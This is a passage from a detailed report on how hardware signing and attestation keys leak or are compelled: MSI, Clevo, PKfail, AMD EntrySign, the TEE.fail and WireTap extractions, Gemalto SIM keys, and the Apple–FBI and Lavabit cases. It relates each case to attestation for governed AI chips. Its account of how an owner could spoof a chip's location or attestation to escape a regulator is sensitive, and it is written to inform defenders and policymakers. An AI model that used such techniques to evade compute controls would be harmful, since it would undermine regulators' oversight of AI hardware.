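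The MSI leak's effect on other manufacturers is less clear. Binarly wrote that Boot Guard might not be effective on some devices with 11th- to 13th-generation Intel processors, and named Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro among the manufacturers affected. Supermicro told ServeTheHome on 9 May 2023 that, based on its current review, its products were not affected. Two months later Binarly reported finding a leaked key on Supermicro devices, but the key came from the Lenovo leak. Both statements about Supermicro could be true if the company had checked only for keys from MSI.

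### A debug key shared by several brands

The MSI data also contained a key that authorises the orange state, one of several debug states in Intel's chips. In this state, the PC maker can debug its own parts of the system. In the normal state, called green, the debug functions are locked, and in the red state Intel can debug everything.

Binarly considers this key more powerful than the Boot Guard keys because it lets someone control what the processor executes over a USB connection. On the platforms that use it, the same key also signs the Boot Policy Manifest and the firmware for power management and sensors. Someone who has the key can therefore both sign rogue firmware and make changes to a running machine, while a careful design would require a separate key for each.

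Binarly detected the key on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs, and found a copy in ASUS source code. Separately, a developer at Aaeon, an ASUS company, had put production firmware code in a public repository, along with private keys that unlock debugging on devices with Intel's Apollo Lake processors. Some of that firmware runs on devices for critical infrastructure.

The practical risk is uncertain. Binarly thinks the key may be left over from pre-production versions, and finished hardware should refuse pre-production keys. But the key is present on products from five brands, which suggests that pre-production and production keys were not kept fully separate.

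### Clevo's update package, 2025

Clevo, another Taiwanese company, makes laptops that other companies sell under their own names. In March 2025, the researcher Thierry Laurion told Binarly that Clevo's firmware update packages appeared to contain Boot Guard keys. Binarly confirmed that one program in the packages included the private keys for both manifests. Clevo was distributing the keys to its customers, so getting them didn't require breaking into the company.

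Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists the products on which Binarly found the matching public keys, including a laptop from XPG and several Gigabyte models from the G5, G6 and G7 series. One Gigabyte model had received new firmware in February 2025, a month before Laurion's report.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, made the problem public in October 2025 in *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (VU#538470). It warns that an attacker who can write to a device's flash memory, through physical access or a privileged update mechanism, could install rogue firmware that Boot Guard accepts. Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the software containing the keys but had not announced a fix for affected laptops.

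CERT/CC lists the status of 25 organisations. It lists seven, including Intel and Insyde, as not affected and the other 18, including Clevo and Gigabyte, as "unknown". Seven months after the first report, a company whose laptops Binarly had identified by model had still not given CERT/CC an answer it could publish.

### PKfail: test keys in finished products

Once Boot Guard has finished and the firmware is running, UEFI Secure Boot controls which boot program and operating system may start. Its top key, the Platform Key, authorises changes to a second set of keys. Those keys authorise changes to the lists of permitted and forbidden software. Someone who has the private Platform Key can therefore add any program to the permitted list.

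American Megatrends (AMI) supplies firmware that many PC makers adapt for their products. Its reference code came with a test Platform Key, which each maker was supposed to replace with its own. Many makers shipped products with these test keys still in place, although the keys' certificates have the words "DO NOT TRUST" in their names.

For *PKfail* (2024), Binarly scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. More than 10% used an untrusted key, as did 8% of those released in the previous four years. The oldest affected image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Binarly identified 22 different untrusted keys and almost 850 affected devices, from makers including Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, HP, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro.

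AMI had shared the test keys with its commercial partners, so employees at many companies could have had access to them. The private half of one key later became public in a repository of Aaeon's source code, where only a four-character password protected the key. Binarly's report dates this leak to 2022, while Matrosov and Pagani's later slides date it to January 2023. According to the slides, the repository stayed online until AMI sent a takedown request in June 2023. Binarly's scan found the leaked key in 364 products, the first from April 2018. The leak therefore exposed people who had bought those computers years earlier, even though nothing on their machines had changed.

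An attacker still needs privileged access to the computer to use the key. The attack then doesn't depend on a programming error, because the firmware accepts the key as its owner's. Binarly tested this on a Gigabyte device and ran an unapproved program with Secure Boot switched on.

The industry had known about the problem since 2016, when the problem received an official vulnerability number. The number of affected firmware images fell between 2017 and 2020, then began rising again. In 2019, the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates, began searching them for the words "DO NOT TRUST", but the search missed keys that manufacturers had stored in compressed form.

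Binarly also opened a free service for checking firmware. By October 2025, users had submitted 13,125 firmware images, and 1,380 (10.5%) contained untrusted keys. This is close to the rate in Binarly's own scan, although people who submit firmware may be more likely to suspect a problem. The keys turned up on cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines as well as PCs.

PKfail is easier to repair than a leaked Boot Guard key because the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory rather than in fuses. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no new firmware with the problem in 2025. However, Intel's *PKFail* (2024) states that all the Intel products on Binarly's list had reached end of support and would not receive updates.

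### AMD's example key

AMD's processors accept a microcode update only if it passes a signature check. Researchers at Google found a flaw in this check, now known as CVE-2024-56161 or EntrySign, that let them make updates the processors accepted. Matrosov and Pagani quote the researchers' explanation that AMD had used an example key from a publication by the US standards agency NIST, and kept using it from the first generation of its Zen processors until at least the fourth.

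SP 800-38B describes a message authentication code, a type of checksum that protects data only while its key is secret. Anyone could look up the key AMD used. Because the flaw was in the method of checking updates, someone could make an update that passed without having AMD's private signing key.

Matrosov and Pagani describe rogue microcode as very difficult to detect. It can change what any processor instruction does. Their example is an instruction that should return a random number but instead always returned 4. Programs that relied on that instruction alone to create cryptographic keys would create predictable ones.

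This affects SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating a cloud customer's virtual machine from the company that runs the server. Both the isolation and the attestation depend on the processor carrying out instructions as AMD designed them. A server operator who loaded rogue microcode could change that behavior without changing the customer's software or its hash. Besides the hash, the customer would need reliable evidence about the microcode from a part of the chip that rogue microcode could not influence.

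### Why the same failures recur

PC firmware passes through several companies before it reaches a customer. Intel or AMD supplies reference code, a firm such as AMI or Insyde turns it into a firmware product, a contract manufacturer adapts it, and a brand sells the computer. Each company may expect the next one to replace the test keys. Binarly's main criticism of Intel's paper is that good documentation is not enough if nobody checks the products that customers receive. Checking would not be hard for Boot Guard, because the firmware stores the public keys uncompressed and anyone can compare them with a list of known test keys.

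Because of the chain of suppliers, buyers also cannot tell from a laptop's brand whose key it depends on. Gigabyte could have protected its own keys perfectly and still sold laptops that accept firmware signed with Clevo's.

Many of the leaked keys were stored as ordinary files. Most tools that generate Boot Guard signing keys are designed to read the private key from a file, according to Binarly, so developers keep it near the source code and both leak together. A hardware security module would have stopped the MSI thieves from copying the keys, though perhaps not from requesting signatures while inside the network.

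Each leak affected more machines because manufacturers reused keys across products. MSI used the same update-signing key for different products, and one AMI test key protected both gaming laptops and server motherboards. Separate keys for each model would limit the damage from a breach only if the manufacturer also stored them separately. One breach at MSI exposed the keys for more than a hundred products.

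AMD's example key was already published, so better storage would not have helped. Better storage also doesn't keep test keys out of finished products, where they can remain even after someone reports them. In 2024 Binarly found that Supermicro had signed part of the firmware for its server-management controllers with a test key. That key is not known to have leaked, but Matrosov and Pagani reported in 2025 that Supermicro was still using it in its latest firmware.

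## Device identity keys taken from chips, factories and suppliers

A stolen device identity key should endanger only one chip, unlike a leaked firmware-signing key. How much this limit helps depends on what the verifier checks.

Many verifiers check only that the certificate chain leads to the manufacturer's root CA and that the measurements match approved firmware, so they accept an attestation from any genuine chip. An attacker who extracts the key from one chip can therefore sign attestations for any number of other machines, including machines with no protection. The attacker can also claim any measurements, because the chip no longer controls what its key signs.

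If a thief uses one stolen device key on a thousand fake machines, they all appear to be the same chip. A verifier who tracks identities will notice, and revoking one certificate stops them all. Imitating a thousand different chips requires a thousand device keys, which is a reason to steal them in bulk from a factory or supplier. A thief with the provisioning CA key doesn't need stolen device keys, because the CA key can be used to give every fake chip its own identity.

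### Attestation keys from Intel servers, 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks that extract attestation keys from Intel servers. The first, WireTap, affects SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. It requires physical access and equipment that costs less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

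*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes the consequences. The researchers got a key in less than 45 minutes and demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks, which let strangers contribute servers and rely on attestation to prevent cheating. With a forged attestation, the researchers joined the test version of one network, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that its servers share.

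The second attack, TEE.fail, affects newer servers with DDR5 memory and also works against TDX, Intel's technology for isolating whole virtual machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment also cost less than $1,000, compared with the roughly $170,000 they cite from earlier work. They consider the attack within reach of hobbyists. The machines they attacked had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", so installing updates would not have prevented the theft.

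Each Intel server has a provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys the server uses to sign attestations. It is a device identity key, distinct from the similarly named provisioning CA key. Once the researchers had a server's certification key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX attestation. One of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as "UpToDate".

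The researchers also ran GPU workloads unprotected while passing NVIDIA's attestation, without a key from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on the CPU's attestation as well as the GPU's. The researchers could forge the CPU's, so they could present a real attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on a programming notebook tool and a language model chat interface, both built with Phala Network's software.

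A nonce does not prevent this kind of relay, because it proves that the GPU signed the response recently but not where the GPU is. A regulator who requests an attestation from a governed chip has the same problem if the owner can forward the request to a genuine chip elsewhere and return that chip's response.

The results for AMD were less serious. On a recent AMD server, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes the customer's secrets, but AMD's hardware does not use that key to sign attestations. When the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

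### Why Intel and AMD did not plan a fix

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. In its response to WireTap, Intel cited its own 2021 publication on the limits of its memory encryption and said it did not plan to issue an official vulnerability number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected and maintains the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations.

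A software update would not be enough to stop the attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, and they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The companies' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, since the bank can rely on the provider's guards and locks to keep attackers away from the hardware. It isn't reasonable for the blockchain networks or for governed chips, where the owner of the hardware may be the attacker.

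### A software attack on AMD's device secret, 2026

In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker can use software alone, without physical access, to extract the root device secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of server processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker must fully control the server's software and be able to change its stored firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely.

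AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. The key that signs attestations depends on the firmware's security version number, which runs from 0 to 255. In simplified terms, the fixed boot code starts from the root secret t₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly.

tᵢ₋₁ = H(tᵢ)

Firmware with version number 7 receives a secret derived from t₇. It can compute t₆ and all lower values, but not t₈, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. An attacker who takes over version 7 therefore cannot sign as version 8. The real design repeats this calculation for three layers of firmware and microcode, each with its own version number.

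The scheme fails if someone obtains t₂₅₅, since every other value can be computed from it. Shen and Qin obtained it by combining a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with weak protection of the processor's fuses. They could then forge attestations for any firmware version, even one the machine had never run, so a verifier that required the newest version could still be deceived.

AMD published a security notice about the first part of the attack. Shen and Qin quote a reply of 29 April 2026 about the second part, in which AMD relayed an internal expert's view that no action was necessary because the second part depends on the first, and therefore on a vulnerability that was already public. This is not very reassuring, because AMD introduced version-dependent keys to deal with attackers who reinstall old firmware with known flaws, and the permanent boot code in these processors does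 not stop them.

Shen and Qin suggest that AMD could derive the keys from a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, so that altered firmware would get the wrong keys. This would block one of their two ways of obtaining the secret. AMD would also be unable to issue several firmware releases under one version number, and newer firmware could no longer produce keys for older versions.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on Milan but not on later generations. In 2021, other researchers had already extracted keys from AMD processors up to the same generation, but their method required physical tampering. The software attack matters to cloud customers because a data centre's locks do not stop its server administrators from running it.

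### Copies made at the factory

Extracting keys from finished chips takes time for each chip, but someone who copies device secrets during manufacture can collect thousands of identities before the chips reach buyers.

In its threat analysis for Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers to consider whether the equipment that puts secrets into chips could leak them or put the same secret into several devices. Devices with the same secret would have the same identity key, so a verifier could not tell them apart. The fuses hold the secret in scrambled form, so anyone who copied it would also need a key built into the circuit design to unscramble it. CHIPS Alliance also asks manufacturers to consider who at the factory can use that key.

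An impostor at the factory can also submit a different key for certification without accessing the chip's secret. Caliptra 1.0 has this weakness, which version 2.0 addresses.

If the impostor replaces a real chip's request, that chip gets a certificate that doesn't match its key, and its first attestation should fail. If the impostor adds an extra request instead, every real chip still works, and the manufacturer would have to notice that its CA had issued more certificates than the factory had made chips. CHIPS Alliance treats the factory's operational security as outside its specification.

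Secrets can also leak after delivery. The random bits that an owner can add to a Caliptra chip do not protect them if someone later reads the fuses, for example when the owner returns the chip for repair.

An attacker may also be able to steal many identities at once from the manufacturer itself, since Intel can derive its processors' keys, as CENSUS noted. The *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* post argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every CPU they sell, but it calls this part of its argument speculative.

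### SIM keys and Gemalto

The best-known report of bulk key theft from a supplier concerns SIM cards. Each card contains a secret key that identifies the subscriber to the mobile network and helps encrypt calls. The network operator needs the same key, so the card's manufacturer has to send it a copy.

*The Great SIM Heist*, by Jeremy Scahill and Josh Begley in The Intercept (February 2015), reported that the British and American intelligence agencies GCHQ and NSA had stolen SIM keys in bulk, based on secret documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described an intrusion into the network of Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM manufacturer, and searches of emails and file transfers for keys being sent to operators. One document gave a count of 300,000 keys for mobile users in Somalia.

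Gemalto published its findings six days after the article. It concluded that the two agencies had probably carried out an operation against it, and linked the operation to sophisticated attacks it had detected in 2010 and 2011. But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said that by 2010 it already used a secure transfer system with most customers, and that it had never sold cards to the Somali operator.

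The two accounts agree that an operation probably took place but not on how much it yielded. Six days is a short time to investigate a years-old intrusion by intelligence agencies, so Gemalto's assurance about the scale deserves some caution. If Gemalto is right about its customers, the Somali keys must have come from another supplier or from the operator.

Attestation can avoid the weakest part of the SIM system, because a chip that generates its own key pair only has to send the factory the public key, which is useless to a thief. But if factory equipment generates the device secret and loads it into the chip, a copy exists outside the chip at least briefly, and the factory has to protect it much as Gemalto had to protect SIM keys.

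### Shared attestation keys in Android phones

Android phones can use attestation to show an app that they run approved software. For years, manufacturers loaded the attestation keys into phones at the factory, and many phones shared each key. Google suggested in its compatibility rules that 100,000 phones share a key so that apps could not use it to track an individual owner.

Some of these keys leaked, and people used them to make modified phones pass as unmodified. Many people can use the same leaked key, and a verifier cannot easily single them out because thousands of devices normally share it. But a key made for one phone model would be suspicious if it turned up on many other models.

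Google publishes a list of revoked attestation certificates and tells app developers to check it. Revocation works here at the scale of a consumer product, but because groups of devices share keys, revoking a leaked key can cause honest owners in the same group to fail attestation too. A leaked key also continues to work until Google learns of the leak.

Google has since changed how phones get their keys. Under a system introduced with Android 12 and required from Android 13, the factory records only a public key from each phone, and Google later issues short-lived certificates over the internet. The factory therefore has no private attestation keys for a thief to copy, and replacing a phone's identity no longer requires changing a factory-installed key. Governed chips do not need Android's shared keys, because the regulator wants to identify each individual chip.

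### Tying an attestation to one expected device

Generating secrets inside the chip is the most direct defence against factory copying. In its subsystem mode, Caliptra 2.0 can create the 512-bit device secret with its own random number generator. CHIPS Alliance also allows manufacturers to use an external HSM, so a buyer who knows only that a chip contains Caliptra can't tell which method the factory used. Neither method prevents someone from extracting the secret from the finished chip.

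A register of issued certificates helps against impostors. If the manufacturer records one certificate for each chip it makes, an auditor can look for certificates without a matching chip. A public log would let outsiders check too. A register does not reveal that someone has copied a real chip's key, because the chip's certificate is genuine and belongs on the list.

To guard against stolen device keys, a verifier can accept attestations only from particular chips. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of CPUs that users know to be in physically secure places, as a stricter option than checking the location. On Intel's servers, a TDX attestation already contains the identifier needed for this, which is unique to the processor. The Ritual engineer found that every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled who could join or added such controls.

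Someone has to decide which chips belong on the list. Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a statement in which a server's operator signs the server's identifier to confirm that it controls the machine. If the operator resets the server's identity, the identifier changes and old endorsements stop working. The tools for using these endorsements had not been released when the engineer wrote, and nobody had announced an equivalent for SEV-SNP. A separate project called Proof of Cloud sends people to check that a particular provider controls particular hardware, which is slow because they have to check every CPU.

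*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic way to link an attestation to a cloud company's machine. The verifier requests two signed statements, one from the Intel processor and one from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud company. Both contain measurements of the same virtual machine, and the verifier checks that the measurements match. A thief with only a stolen Intel key cannot produce the second statement. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Intel servers in Google's cloud, but it does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for measurements taken after a virtual machine starts.

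This method relies on the cloud company to protect its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That may be true when the victim is a customer, but the argument is weaker when the company owns governed chips and wants to escape a restriction on them. The regulator would then need its own record of each chip's identity, or an independent party to inspect the hardware.

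In the example of accelerator 1001, the owner wants to move the chip abroad secretly. If the regulator recorded the chip's identity key beforehand, the owner cannot answer with a key taken from another, cheaper chip. But the owner can still extract the key from accelerator 1001 itself, leave behind a computer that signs with it, and send the chip away, and the regulator will receive attestations from the identity it expects.

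With a list of expected devices, the owner therefore has to extract a separate key for every chip. The TEE.fail researchers took about 15 minutes to extract a key, according to the Ritual engineer. At that rate, one person could extract the keys of 1,000 servers in about 250 hours, not counting preparation. The 15-minute figure is for Intel servers with separate memory modules. An H100's memory is inside the same package as its processor, which makes this attack much harder, so the time needed for a governed AI chip could be very different.

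## When a government orders a manufacturer to sign

A government with legal power over a manufacturer can order it to use its signing keys or hand them over, so the government doesn't need to steal them. It can make four different demands in such an order.

- The company must hand over the key. The government can then sign anything it likes without asking again, and its copy can leak like any other.
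- The company must sign code that the government wrote. It keeps the key and receives each file before signing it, but its engineers write nothing.
- The company must write the code itself and then sign it. Its engineers know what the code does and can limit it to one device.
- The company must keep the order secret. This demand accompanies one of the others and prevents the company from warning customers or verifiers.

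### Why an order can achieve more than a stolen key

An exact list of approved hashes protects a regulator from someone who has stolen only the firmware-signing key, but not from a manufacturer acting under a government order. That manufacturer can sign rogue firmware and publish its hash as a reference value. It can also certify chips that don't exist and have its online verification service approve them.

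Manufacturers can keep each key in a separate HSM under a separate team, so a thief who breaks into one system does not get the other keys. This does not protect against a government order to the company, because all the teams work for it.

Compelled signing also leaves fewer traces than theft, because a manufacturer can list the rogue firmware as an official release and add a nonexistent chip to its production records. An audit of its HSMs would find only signatures made by authorised staff in the usual way.

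Suppose the manufacturer's home government wants accelerator 1001 to report a false location to a foreign regulator. The manufacturer signs a "version 8" of the firmware that does this and publishes a matching manifest, so the regulator sees a routine update. To detect the false report, the regulator needs evidence from outside the company. For example, it could compile the firmware from inspected source code and find that the hash is different.

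A government's power to order a manufacturer to sign matters most when countries use governed chips to check on each other. If two countries agree to limit AI training and rely on chips made in one of them, that country's government can order the manufacturer to produce false evidence of compliance.

Ordering a manufacturer to sign is subject to limits that stealing its key is not. The government needs jurisdiction over the company, which may challenge the order in court or make it public. A judge can restrict the order to one device. Employees also have to cooperate. *Another FBI Filing on the San Bernardino iPhone Case* (Schneier, March 2016) links to a report that Apple's engineers might refuse to help the FBI even if Apple lost in court. Most of these limits no longer apply once a company has handed over its key.

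### The San Bernardino iPhone, 2016

The best-documented attempt to compel a signature concerned an iPhone 5C. One of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 had used the phone, which belonged to the county that employed him. The county agreed to a search and the FBI had a warrant, but the phone had a passcode and could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The FBI couldn't install an operating system that lacked this safeguard, because an iPhone runs only an operating system that Apple has signed.

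On 16 February 2016, prosecutors applied for an order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets US federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted it the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to help disable the erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and remove any deliberate delay between guesses.

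The order suggested that Apple provide a signed software file that would run from the phone's working memory without changing the installed operating system. The file would contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could load the file at its own premises and give the FBI remote access.

The two sides disagreed about how well the identifier would protect other iPhones. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors argued that the file would be useless to a thief, because changing the identifier to match another phone would invalidate Apple's signature and that phone would refuse to run the file.

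Apple (2016) replied that it writes one operating system for all phones of a given model. It adds a signature for each device during installation. Once the new software existed, Apple or an intruder with enough access could probably prepare it for another phone of the same model in minutes.

Both descriptions can be correct. The signature protects other phones from someone who steals only the finished file, but not from a second court order or an intruder who can also obtain signatures. Further orders were likely because FBI Director James Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in future cases.

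Firmware for a governed chip could be limited to one unit in the same way. However, *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, an American Civil Liberties Union guide for software developers, points out that signatures tied to individual devices make it easier to send a malicious update to one target while everyone else receives the normal one.

The parties also disagreed about whether a court could make a company write software. Prosecutors relied partly on a 1980 appeals court decision that upheld an order for a telephone company to program its computers to trace calls. Apple answered that this "programming" had consisted of a technician using a teletypewriter, and that the telephone company already had and used the tracing functions. The software the FBI wanted did not yet exist, and Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to create it. Prosecutors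 considered that a small burden for a company with more than 100,000 employees.

Prosecutors suggested in a footnote that the FBI could modify the phone's software itself if Apple gave it the source code and the private signing key. They had not asked for these because they believed Apple would find the request "less palatable", but they noted that the alternative might mean less work for Apple's programmers.

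Elsewhere in the same filing, prosecutors called the source code and signing key "the keys to the kingdom". They argued that if Apple could guard those, it could also guard the new software. Apple called the footnote an implicit threat with catastrophic security implications.

The FBI might not have managed without Apple's help. Prosecutors quoted an Apple engineer's statement that the government would know too little about Apple's software to be effective, even with the source code and the key.

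### Whether a signature is speech

Apple also relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The company argued that writing code is a form of speech, and that signing the code would mean endorsing software it considered dangerous.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Apple in a brief that many computer scientists signed. One of them explained in Freedom to Tinker's *Apple/FBI* that the argument about signatures would hold even if the FBI wrote the code. The same post quotes a Professor Richards, who doubted the general claim that code is speech but accepted the narrower claim that Apple would make a false statement to a customer who trusted it by authenticating a security update as true when it was false. Richards added that the law on this question was underdeveloped.

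Prosecutors replied that courts regularly compel witnesses to speak, that only Apple would ever see the code, and that the public would understand that Apple had acted because the law required it.

The last two answers are much weaker for attestation. A certificate or manifest has an audience outside the company, since verifiers use it to decide whether to trust a chip. Verifiers can discount a compelled signature only if they know about the order. If it is secret, they will take the signature as the manufacturer's honest statement, which is the harm Richards described.

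Two days after Apple's reply, Sanchez (2016) warned in *How Apple Could Lose By Winning* that much of Apple's case depended on the demand to write new software. He considered what would happen if the FBI wrote the code and demanded only a signature or the key. Courts have long ordered people to produce things they already have, such as documents. An article on the legal website Just Security likewise compared a demand for an existing key to a traditional order under the All Writs Act.

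Sanchez thought Apple probably kept its key in an HSM that would make copying difficult or impossible, but he doubted this would help much in court. A judge in a separate New York iPhone case had recently rejected the government's comparison with a 1977 Supreme Court decision about a telephone company. In the judge's view, that company had only needed to step aside and let agents carry out authorised surveillance on its property. Sanchez pointed out that letting the FBI use an HSM sounds much closer to stepping aside than writing an operating system does.

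Apple could still have argued that a compelled signature is a compelled endorsement, though Sanchez expected judges to find this less intuitive than the argument about writing software. He also thought two other arguments would survive: that Congress had passed detailed laws on access to digital data without granting this power, and that signed tools for breaking security endanger everyone who uses the product.

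If Sanchez is right, the demands that leave the manufacturer with the least control are the easiest to defend in court. A manufacturer that writes the code itself can limit what the code does. One that signs the government's code has to inspect it for hidden functions, and one that hands over its key can no longer control what is signed with it.

The California court never ruled on any of this. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the government asked on 21 March to postpone the next day's hearing because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later, the government reported that it had accessed the data, and it withdrew its case. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California reviewed the government's status report and cancelled the original order in its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016).

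### Lavabit, where the government demanded a key

In their footnote about Apple's signing key, prosecutors cited the case of Lavabit, a small secure email service, as a precedent. The US government had demanded Lavabit's private encryption keys in 2013 while investigating one customer, presumably Edward Snowden.

The government first ordered Lavabit to record data about that customer's communications. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, replied that the information was encrypted. The government then obtained a grand jury subpoena and a search warrant for the keys, according to *In re: Under Seal*, a brief supporting Lavabit's appeal. As Just Security explains, the keys would expose communications data for all 400,000 Lavabit customers.

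Levison refused, and the court fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until it complied. Schneier wrote that Levison then shut the service down rather than turn over the key, but the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key* reports that Lavabit handed over the keys and closed shortly afterwards. The second account is more reliable because the ACLU of Virginia took part in the appeal and the supporting brief also records that Lavabit provided the keys.

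The appeal did not settle whether a court can compel a company to give up its keys. Homan and Kincaid (2014), in *United States v. Lavabit*, explain that the appeals court upheld the penalty in April 2014 because Lavabit's only objection in the lower court, a single sentence, was not enough to preserve the issue for appeal.

Lavabit's keys protected internet connections and did not sign firmware, so the government could use them to read messages but not to change what customers' computers ran. However, the government wanted information about one person, and the keys affected every customer. A chipmaker that surrendered its firmware-signing key to help investigate one chip would likewise affect all its customers.

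### British, Australian and Chinese powers

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, to give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the operator to maintain the ability to help with future warrants, including warrants to interfere with devices. It can also require the operator to remove encryption or other protection that the operator itself applied.

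The Act doesn't mention firmware signing, but a company that controls devices through signed updates could plausibly receive a notice requiring it to remain able to send a modified update. It is less clear that a chipmaker counts as a telecommunications operator. The definition is broad, and a company that runs online services for its customers' chips comes closer to meeting it than one that only sells hardware. A company that receives a notice may not reveal the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission.

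The best-known notice went to Apple and concerned cloud storage rather than firmware. In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to data encrypted with Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that prevents Apple from reading users' data. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

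The government wanted to keep even the bare details of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users.

Apple could respond by withdrawing a feature. A chipmaker is less able to do this, because chips it has already sold will continue to accept its signatures.

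Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 covers chipmakers more clearly. It applies to companies that supply software or make components for equipment likely to be used in Australia. A technical assistance notice requires a company to give help it can already provide, while a technical capability notice can require it to develop a new ability. The help listed in the Act includes removing protection that the company applied and installing software, so signing firmware could plausibly qualify.

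However, a notice cannot require a company to build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but excludes one that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The Act forbids even a selective weakness if it is likely to endanger other people's information.

Under these rules, an order to hand over a firmware-signing key would probably be unlawful, because the key affects every chip that accepts it. An order to sign firmware for one identified chip might be lawful, depending on how easily someone could adapt the firmware for other devices, the question on which Apple and the FBI disagreed.

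Disclosing an Australian notice without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A company may consult a lawyer and may publish the total number of notices it has received over a period of at least six months.

China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, is much less specific. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that cooperation. The law doesn't mention firmware or keys, but its wording is broad enough to cover a request to sign. It has no equivalent of Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses and doesn't require a judge's approval.

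Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has argued, citing a legal opinion it commissioned, that Chinese law does not oblige it to install backdoors. The law requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of organisations and individuals, but it doesn't explain how a company could refuse a request, and obstructing intelligence work can lead to detention.

| Power | Could it cover signing firmware? | May the company disclose the order? |
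|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act | Unsettled, since the Apple case ended without a ruling | Yes, unless a court orders secrecy |
| UK technical capability notice | Plausibly, if the company counts as a telecommunications operator | Only with the minister's permission |
| Australian assistance and capability notices | Plausibly for one target, but probably not for a whole class of devices | No, apart from legal advice, overall numbers and authorised disclosures |
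| China's National Intelligence Law | Plausibly, because the duty to cooperate is so broad | No |

All four governments may be able to demand a signature, but each can enforce its demand only against companies and people within its reach. This is a reason to require signers in several countries.

### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia had designed this AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said, citing unnamed American AI experts, that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence of a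 backdoor.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them too. He distinguished such features from optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

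Nvidia's answer concerns functions already in the chip and doesn't rule out harmful firmware that Nvidia might have to sign later. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which runs firmware signed by Nvidia. A chip that leaves the factory without a backdoor could therefore get one through an update, even if Nvidia's statement was true when it was made.

A Chinese data centre would have some protection, because it decides which driver to install and the driver normally includes the firmware. It could keep an old version, or compare the hash of a new version with the hash of the one that customers in other countries received. The comparison would reveal an update made only for China, but not a harmful function that Nvidia had included in everyone's firmware.

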